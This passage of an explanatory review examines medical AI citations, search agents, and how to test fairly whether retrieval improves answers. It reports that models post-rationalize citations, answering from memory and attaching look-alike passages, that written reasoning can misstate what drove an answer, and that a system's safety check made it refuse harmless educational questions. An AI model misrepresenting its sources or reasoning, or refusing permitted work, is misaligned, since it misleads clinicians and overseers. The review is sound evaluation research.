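Wu and colleagues built an automated pipeline, SourceCheckup, to measure how well the pages a model cites support its answers. GPT-4 splits each response into single statements and compares each one with every page the response lists. Its verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, slightly above the doctors' average agreement with each other (85%). The links from GPT-4 with web search nearly always worked, but the pages supported only 69.4% of its statements, and only 54.3% of its responses had support for every statement. The method is lenient, because a statement passes if any listed page supports it, even one the model cited for a different statement.

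About 80% of this system's responses were fully supported when the question came from a Mayo Clinic page, compared with about 30% when it came from a Reddit forum where patients ask doctors for advice. Those models date from early 2024, but a much newer product does no better. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI Overviews that Google placed above its search results for 3,611 HealthBench questions in September 2026. An automated classifier found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7% (95% interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

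Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher against physicians' criteria. Overviews that cited nothing scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. This may be because Gemini, the model behind the overviews, answers mostly from stored knowledge and attaches sources afterwards, but the finding doesn't establish that. Missing content, rather than false statements, caused 89% of the lost accuracy points, and a well-supported overview can leave out as much as a poorly supported one. Classifier errors would also hide a weak relationship. As Agnoli and colleagues say, a direct test would compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

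#### Exact quotes

A stricter approach is to make the model quote the sentence it relies on. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, which answered 222 clinical questions using sections from four heart and diabetes guidelines. The models had to support each claim with an exact quotation. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the cited section, and a language model judged whether the quotation supported every detail of the claim.

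| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Quote supports the whole claim | Whole claim has support after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

For the last column, Zhang and colleagues also searched the sections that each model had read for quotations that would fully support the claim. This more than doubled Claude Opus 5's score, so most of its failures came from quoting too little of guideline text that did contain what it had written. About 13% of its claims still had a genuine quotation attached but no full support anywhere in the sections. Some detail in those claims probably came from memory or from the model's own inference. The corresponding share of claims for GPT-5.4 was about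 6%.

This is more useful than a count of bad citations because it narrows the search for remembered material to a small group of claims. But it finds only details that the sources lack. If a model recalls a fact that also appears in the guideline, the quotation will still support it.

### Did the model use the page it cites?

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the statement also depends causally on the document. A model post-rationalizes, in their term, when it answers from memory and then attaches whichever passage looks similar, and the resulting citation may still be correct. In the Yale study, more than half of the passages the models cited were irrelevant, which is a failure of correctness that a reader can at least detect.

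To test for post-rationalization, they let a model answer a question with citations, copy a few words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that statement, and ask again. The planted words add no evidence, so a model that cites passages for their content should not change its citation. Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite sources, cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when it came from a random document.

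Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run with no planted text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers inserted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its input. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

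The control mattered most for a variant in which the doctored passage was one the model had already cited for another sentence. Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of 55% for this variant. Khan and Bhuyan found 79% to 90% with planted text and 100% without it, so their high rate came from how they had selected the passages, which were in the answer's citations from the start. The gap between 57% and 15% on the main test is harder to interpret, because the two studies used different models and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared.

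Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents whose developers had trained them from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Given the same five passages, none cited more faithfully than the original model. The experiment could detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so smaller improvements remain possible.

A citation that moves shows that the model chose its citation by matching words. The model might still have read the answer in the Ledger article and then attached the wrong citation number, so the move doesn't show that the answer came from memory. If the citation doesn't move, that doesn't prove the model used the passage either.

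### Looking up an answer the model already has

A search agent's log offers a different kind of evidence because it records the order in which guesses and pages appeared. *LiveBrowseComp*, a study from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. In every model tested, more than half of the queries relied on something the model had introduced in its own reasoning, and the share passed 60% late in the search. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

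The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes agents as mostly using the web to confirm answers they already have. That claim is stronger than the logs support, because a query that comes from the model's own reasoning can still test a guess that may be wrong, as when a doctor looks up a diagnosis she suspects. The count also relies on the reasoning the model wrote down, so it misses evidence that influenced the agent without appearing there.

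For a single answer, the log is most useful for ruling out the pages as the source. If the agent wrote "drug B" before it opened any page, the answer did not come from a page, although reading one may have led the agent to keep it. If "drug B" first appears after the agent opened the guideline, the answer could have come from the guideline or from memory.

The number of search turns is a weaker clue. Agents solved many BrowseComp questions in very few turns. They solved few that quickly on *LiveBrowseComp*, whose questions are about recent events, and their searches were longer, although people found the two sets about equally hard. The agents seem to have started many BrowseComp searches with a candidate answer from memory.

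Tongyi Deep Research fits this pattern in medicine. It took more than twice as many turns per question on MedMCQA, where search helped a lot, as on MedQA, where it helped little. But a search can also be short because the first page contained the answer, so the number of turns isn't enough to tell where any one answer came from.

Agents with similar scores can also depend on memory to very different degrees. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions without tools in at least one of four attempts, and tools added 28.5 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 20.4% and 49.4 points, so the two agents' scores with tools were about 3 points apart. A correct answer from MiniMax is therefore much more likely to be one it could have given without searching.

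Questions about recent events, like those in *LiveBrowseComp*, remove most of this uncertainty because models can answer very few of them without searching. On *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which has 800 questions built from new facts, leading models scored below 11% without tools and below 50% with them. If an agent correctly answers a question about a guideline published after its training ended, the answer much more likely came from the sources, unless the recommendation was easy to guess.

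### Asking the model how it knew

Asking the model whether it used the guideline would be simpler but unreliable, because a model generates its explanation as it generates any other text, and the explanation need not match the computation that produced the answer. The phrase "according to the revised guideline" is likely to appear in a medical answer whether or not the guideline changed the answer.

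Wallat and colleagues treat citations as one kind of self-explanation and point to earlier research on another kind, the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. On some tasks models rely heavily on those steps, and on others they write the steps but don't rely on them. *RFEval* (2026) tests this by inserting flawed reasoning and examining what the model does next. If the model abandons the flaw without saying so, *RFEval* counts this "silent correction" as unfaithful, because the written steps no longer explain the answer. Search agents have a similar problem. Khan and Bhuyan cite a study of two of their three agents, which found that the written reasoning did not always match the agents' searches or the information they retrieved.

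The record of tool calls is more reliable, because the surrounding software writes it. It shows which pages the agent opened and when, but not which of them affected the answer.

### Removing and replacing the cited page

The remaining option is to change what the model can read and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues describe, but do not run, one such test, in which someone alters the relevant information in a cited document. A faithful model should then change its statement or turn to other evidence, including its memory. Such tests come in three basic versions, all of which require repeating the question many times because a model's answers vary from run to run.

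Suppose the model has recommended drug B for the woman with diabetes and cited the revised guideline. A tester saves all the pages the model read and asks the question ten times under each condition. The counts in this example are invented.

| Condition | Runs naming drug A | Runs naming drug B | Runs naming drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| All saved pages | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Revised guideline removed | 7 | 3 | 0 |
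| Revised guideline edited to put drug C first | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The answer here depended on the guideline. The model rarely names drug B from memory, mostly returns to drug A when the guideline page is removed, and follows the page when the page recommends something else.

**Repeating the question closed-book** is the easiest way to test whether the model could have answered from memory. If the model had named drug B in all ten closed-book runs, the citation would be no evidence that it needed the page. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, because a model that never names drug B in ten attempts might still name it up to a quarter of the time.

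**Removing the page** tests whether the answer depended on it. An unchanged answer could mean that the model relied on memory or that another saved page made the same recommendation, so the tester has to remove every page that supports drug B. A changed answer is also ambiguous. If the model names drug B closed-book but not after the removal, the remaining pages may be misleading it, as apparently happened when *LiveBrowseComp* removed the supporting documents from a collection. Replacing the guideline with neutral text of similar length doesn't solve this, so the closed-book runs are needed for comparison.

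Replacing a page with one that says the opposite shows whether the model follows what it reads. If the original page recommends drug B over drug A, but the model tends to remember A, then an edited page that recommends A is a poor test, because an answer of A could come from the page or from memory. Recommending a third drug avoids this problem. The edit also has to be believable, because a model that rejects a page recommending a dangerous dose may have read it carefully and judged it wrong.

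A model can pass the replacement test and still not have needed the page. If it names drug B in every closed-book run and drug C whenever the page is edited to recommend drug C, memory and the original guideline were each enough to produce drug B, so the answer cannot be attributed to just one of them. This is good for the patient as long as the guideline is current, because the model would have followed the page even if it had contradicted the model's memory.

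Small differences between conditions may be due to chance. A fall from nine runs to five after removing a page gives p = 0.14, while a fall from nine to one gives p = 0.001. Forty runs for one answer is too many for a doctor in a clinic, so the tests suit a developer or hospital that audits a sample of answers. They also require control over what the search tool returns. On the live web, an agent that can't open the guideline will search again and may find the same recommendation on another site, and outside testers can't edit the pages that Google's AI Overviews read.

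## What makes a comparison with and without tools unfair or uninformative?

Medical AI products differ in many ways, so one that searches can beat one that doesn't for reasons unrelated to search. Replacing one cited page, by contrast, changes only one thing about what a model reads.

### ChatGPT for Clinicians and the model inside it

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional tests language models on tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, such as consultations, documentation and medical research. It has 525 cases drawn from real conversations, and a language model grades each reply against physicians' criteria. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

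The product combines the model with a search of peer-reviewed sources, a deep research feature and reusable templates for jobs such as referral letters. It probably also has its own standing instructions. The Decoder's article does not specify which of these were active during the test, or whether GPT-5.4 could search the web when it ran alone, so search could account for all, part or none of the 10.9-point gap.

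The gap is probably real. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested a competing system from their company, TietAI, on the same 525 cases and estimated a standard error of about 2.3 points. If OpenAI's two scores are equally uncertain, the standard error of their difference is about 3.3 points, and the gap is more than three times that. But OpenAI has not published the individual replies, the grader's transcripts or confidence intervals, so outsiders can't tell where the extra points came from.

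Newer scores don't settle the question either. MDIA, which runs on Google's Gemini models and has 14 tools, scored 62.7. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists 63.4 but gives no score for the same model without search. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant does about as well as the company's frontier models on a group of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional. It doesn't say whether the models could search.

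Two more runs would help a great deal, one of GPT-5.4 with the clinical search but no other part of the product, and one of the full product with its search turned off.

### What NOHARM's ranking can establish

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since revised) compared 20 language models with four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before answering. The researchers took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and altered details to protect the patients. They added ten variants of each, with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 items. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and a language model matched each reply against those ratings.

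Following a system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no statistically significant differences among them.

The ranking is useful to a hospital choosing between products, because the hospital would buy the whole product. But the ranking can't show that retrieval made the clinical tools safer, because the study didn't test any of them with retrieval turned off. The tools may also differ from the general models in their underlying model, training and instructions.

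Instructions matter because more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a model can reduce by being more thorough, without looking anything up. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. They suggest that the tools' developers had already tuned their instructions for medical advice. The clinical tools as a group still outperformed the four best general models under every prompt, even though the researchers chose those four separately for each prompt, which should have favoured the general models. Prompting therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the rest could come from retrieval, training or the choice of underlying model.

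Two of the companies have used the results in their marketing. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) says its tool "ranks #1 again" ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health, but the differences among the four were not statistically significant. The claim in Phull's *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (2026) is more defensible, because the clinical tools did beat the general models as a group.

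### Different models, instructions and software

The software around a model, often called a harness, assembles the model's instructions, passes on the user's messages and runs the model's tools. Two products that use the same model can score differently because their harnesses differ.

In 115 of HealthBench Professional's 525 cases, the user sends more than one message, but a common test script passes only the last one to the model. A model might receive "now show me a table of permitted foods" without the earlier question that identifies the diet. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that passing the whole conversation raised MDIA's score from 52.2 to 58.5.

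Their comparison is also confounded by a change of model. The 52.2 matches the score of an earlier version that reasoned with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the 58.5 came from a version with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both versions, the score rose from 50.6 to 58.5, a gain of 7.9 points. OpenAI has not documented how it handled these conversations. Passing whole conversations to ChatGPT for Clinicians but only the last messages to GPT-5.4 could by itself produce most of the 10.9-point gap, although nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

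A medical harness does not always help. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) ran models in their native harness and in a medical one. On 107 tasks, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 68.2% to 74.5% in the medical harness, while GPT-5.5's fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. GPT-5.5 therefore scored higher in the native harness and GPT-5.4 in the medical one, though differences this small could be due to chance.

A fair test of search uses the same dated version of the model and the same conversation with and without search, and changes only whether the tool is available. The instructions with search have to mention the tool but should otherwise be the same. For example, they shouldn't tell the model to be thorough or to think like a specialist unless the instructions without search do too.

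### More time to reason

A model that searches usually also writes more reasoning, because it has to plan each query and consider each page. That extra reasoning can raise a score without any retrieved information. *MeditronFO* (2026) cites OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-120b on the original HealthBench, where the model scored 53.0 at low reasoning effort and 57.6 at high effort. If a quick closed-book run is compared with a long search run, several points of the apparent gain from search could therefore come from the extra reasoning.

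The limit on how many messages an agent can use can also change a result. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open models as search agents on questions from recent Cochrane reviews. In the harder version, which hid the reviews, the ranking of the four models changed when the message limit was doubled. However, an update to the software that ran the models had also changed one of their default settings between the two runs, so the message limit was not the only difference.

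Researchers cannot match the two conditions exactly, because a searching model reads documents that a closed-book model does not. But they can set the same reasoning effort in both, count the text the model writes separately from the text it reads, and add a closed-book run with the largest reasoning allowance available. If that run eliminates most of the difference in accuracy, search was not the main cause of that difference.

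### Search that the model never uses

If search is optional, a zero gain could mean that search didn't help or that the model hardly searched.

Wu and colleagues had the same problem with human subjects. They randomly assigned 101 doctors to work on cases with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any resource they liked. Some doctors who could use AI did not, so the researchers reported results both by assigned group and by whether the doctor had used AI. The gap was larger in the second analysis, but they call that analysis exploratory because doctors who choose to use AI may differ in skill or have harder cases.

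Models may search mainly when a question is hard, so comparing the questions on which a model searched with those on which it didn't would mix the effect of search with the difficulty of the question. A better comparison uses only the questions on which the model searched and compares its answers with its closed-book answers to the same questions. A run that requires at least one search per question would measure the effect of the tool when the model uses it, and a run in which search is optional would measure the accuracy users would get.

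### A web that changes between runs

Search results and the products that use them change over time. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products by hand in April and May 2026 and some automatically in May and June. Every product tested both ways scored lower by hand, and they note that the different dates may have contributed. One company said that it had been updating its system during the test and asked them to repeat it.

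In Gumus's tests on questions from reviews published between July and October 2026, the four agents averaged 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1 when they could find the review. On a 40-question subset, they averaged 0.32 to 0.57 when the tools hid the review and returned only records from before the date of the review's own literature search. An agent tested shortly before such a review appeared could therefore score much lower than the same agent tested afterwards.

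Researchers can reduce this problem by alternating runs with and without tools on the same days and saving every page the model reads. Limiting the search to records dated before a fixed cutoff also helps, but Gumus warns that records with wrong dates can get through.

### Refusals, empty replies and formatting failures

A run with search can end without an answer for more reasons than a run without it. The model may use up its turns, receive an error from the search tool or stop after its last search without writing a reply. Scoring these runs as wrong answers counts technical faults as medical errors.

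In MDIA's worst run, 20 of the 525 replies were empty. After changes to the software, only one was. Cruz and Rey-Blanco credit the changes with 3 to 4 points, which seems high, because filling in 19 empty replies at an average score of around 60% would add about 2.2 points. Even that is larger than the effect they measured from filtering poor websites out of the search, which raised the score by 1.3 points with one grader and lowered it by 0.7 with another.

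Refusals can have a similar effect. When the MDIA team extended a drug safety check to every kind of task, the system began refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug, and the score dropped by 13.8 points on a trial of 50 cases. Graders can also mistake empty answers for refusals. When Gumus gave a grader empty answers to 30 questions, it marked 14 as refusals, which would have carried an extra penalty. He then rewrote the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

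The conditions with and without tools need the same rule for retrying failed runs. It also helps to report failures separately and to score the results twice, once counting failures as wrong and once excluding from both conditions any question that failed in either. A gain that disappears under the second scoring came from fewer failed runs, which matters to users but is unrelated to medical evidence.

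### Graders who reward length or citations

Search tends to change the form of an answer as well as its content. It may add references, caveats and background, or replace a broad explanation with a short summary of two web pages. A grader who likes or dislikes those features will rate the answers differently even if they are equally good.

HealthBench Professional deducts 0.00294 points out of 100 for every character beyond 2,000. A search condition that adds a 1,000-character reference list to a reply already over 2,000 characters would lose about 3 points. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco cut MDIA's average reply from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, its score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader but fell from 67.7 to 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cut probably removed a few points' worth of useful content, because the average deduction shrank by up to 4.7 points while the GPT-5.4 score rose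 by only about 1. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, however, believe that it removed only padding.

Rules about citations can make a fair comparison impossible. Gumus's criteria offer up to 12 points per question, including 2 for citing relevant sources that the agent found during the session. An agent loses 6 points for citing a source it did not find in the session, even if the source is real. A closed-book model that got everything else right would score 10/12, or 83%, if it cited nothing. If it correctly cited one paper from memory, it would score 4/12, or 33%. These rules suit Gumus's purpose of comparing search agents with each other, but they would greatly exaggerate the benefit of search in a comparison with closed-book models.

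The choice of grader can also change scores by more than search typically does. *MeditronFO* graded gpt-oss-120b with Google's Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader. At low reasoning effort, the score was 6.9 points higher on the full test and 11.6 points higher on its hardest part, but 6.4 points lower on another part. A closed-book score from one grader is therefore not comparable with a search score from another.

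A useful check is to score both conditions again with a grader from another company. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) did this because GPT-5.4 was both its grader and one of the models tested. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader, GPT-5.4's diagnosis score fell only from 64.1% to 63.5%, so self-grading had not noticeably raised it. Physicians should also grade a sample of answers without knowing which condition produced them. Removing the citations isn't always enough to hide this, since the surgeons in the German guideline study still guessed correctly almost every time which answers had used the guideline.

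### Scores too near the top

When a model already scores near 100% without search, a small gain could mean either that search doesn't help or that the score had little room to rise. The same problem occurs with graded conversations. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), nearly every model passed on helpfulness and task completion, so those two measures did little to separate the models.

Harder questions, or the same questions without the answer options, leave more room for search to improve accuracy. Keeping only the questions that the model missed without search, as in the GPT-5 test on Cochrane questions, is a poor solution because it hides any cases where search turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The choice of questions should not depend on how the model under test did on them.

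### Is the gain more than chance?

McNemar's test, which is designed for paired runs, uses only the questions whose result changed. Let $b$ be the number of questions that search rescued and $c$ the number that it spoiled. If search makes no difference, each change is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability that chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

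$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

with a maximum of 1. A value below 0.05 is the usual standard for statistical significance.

Gemini Deep Research answered 97 of 100 MedQA questions correctly without search and 99 with it. Search either corrected two answers and introduced no errors ($p = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.5$) or corrected three and introduced one ($p = 0.625$), so the gain can't be distinguished from chance. Even a perfect score with search would give only $p = 0.25$, because the closed-book run made just three mistakes. The smallest number of changes that can reach significance is six, all in the same direction ($p = 0.03$).

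In the earlier invented example, search corrected 40 of 500 answers and made 20 correct answers wrong. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for that gain. The same gain between two separate sets of 500 questions would have a p-value of about 0.16.

The number of questions needed depends on the net gain $d$ and on the share of answers that change, $D$. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual significance level, it is roughly

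$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 D}{d^2}$$

If search rescues 4% of all questions and spoils 2%, then $D$ is 0.06, $d$ is 0.02, and the test needs about 1,200 questions.

| Net gain | Share of answers that change | Questions needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 4,700 |
| 2 points | 6% | 1,200 |
| 2 points | 12% | 2,400 |
| 4 points | 12% | 600 |
| 10 points | 20% | 160 |

The American MedQA test has 1,273 questions, which is barely enough to detect a 2-point gain and too few if search turns many wrong answers right and many right answers wrong. A sample of 100 questions can reliably detect only very large gains.

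Some of a model's answers change between runs even when the setup is identical. Running the model twice without search shows how many change this way. If adding search changes no more answers than the repeat run did, search probably had little effect.

McNemar's test applies only to answers that are right or wrong, and it assumes that the questions are independent. On a test with partial marks, such as HealthBench Professional, researchers can calculate the difference between the scores with and without tools for each case, then estimate the uncertainty of the average difference. NOHARM's variants of a case are not independent, since a model that misjudges the case is likely to misjudge its variants. Correlations between scores on versions of the same case ranged from 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions of each case, the standard correction divides the number of items by $1 + 10 \times 0.5 = 6$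 at the lowest correlation and by 9.5 at the highest. The 1,100 items are then equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent ones. Wu and colleagues accounted for this by treating each case and its variants as a single unit.

Trying many versions of a system and reporting the best one also produces false gains. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tried a new rule on 50 cases and saw a gain of 3.4 points, but on all 525 it lowered the score by 2.5. They now require a full run before accepting any change. But they developed dozens of versions of MDIA on the same 525 cases that they used for its final score of 62.7, so some of that score may reflect tuning to those cases. Testing on questions the developers had never used would be fairer.

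### What a report should disclose

Rajkomar and colleagues propose that health benchmarks describe the questions they contain, in the way that reporting guidelines require clinical trials to describe their participants. A study of search needs to disclose that and several other things for readers to interpret its gain:

- The exact model version, instructions and run dates for each condition, and which of the four test conditions (closed-book, irrelevant passages, search and gold evidence) it included.
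- The tools available in each condition, whether search was compulsory, and the share of questions on which the model searched.
- The reasoning setting, the limits on turns and text, and how much of each the model used.
- The pages the model read, any blocked sites, and the result of a check for leaked answers.
- The number of refusals, empty replies and unreadable answers, and how the scoring treated them.
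- The grader, any rules about length or citations, and how well the grader agreed with physicians and with a second grader.
- How many versions of the system the team tried, and on which questions.
- The number of questions that were right in both conditions, wrong in both, rescued by search and spoiled by search. From these four counts, a reader can work out the gain, the rescue and harm rates and McNemar's test.
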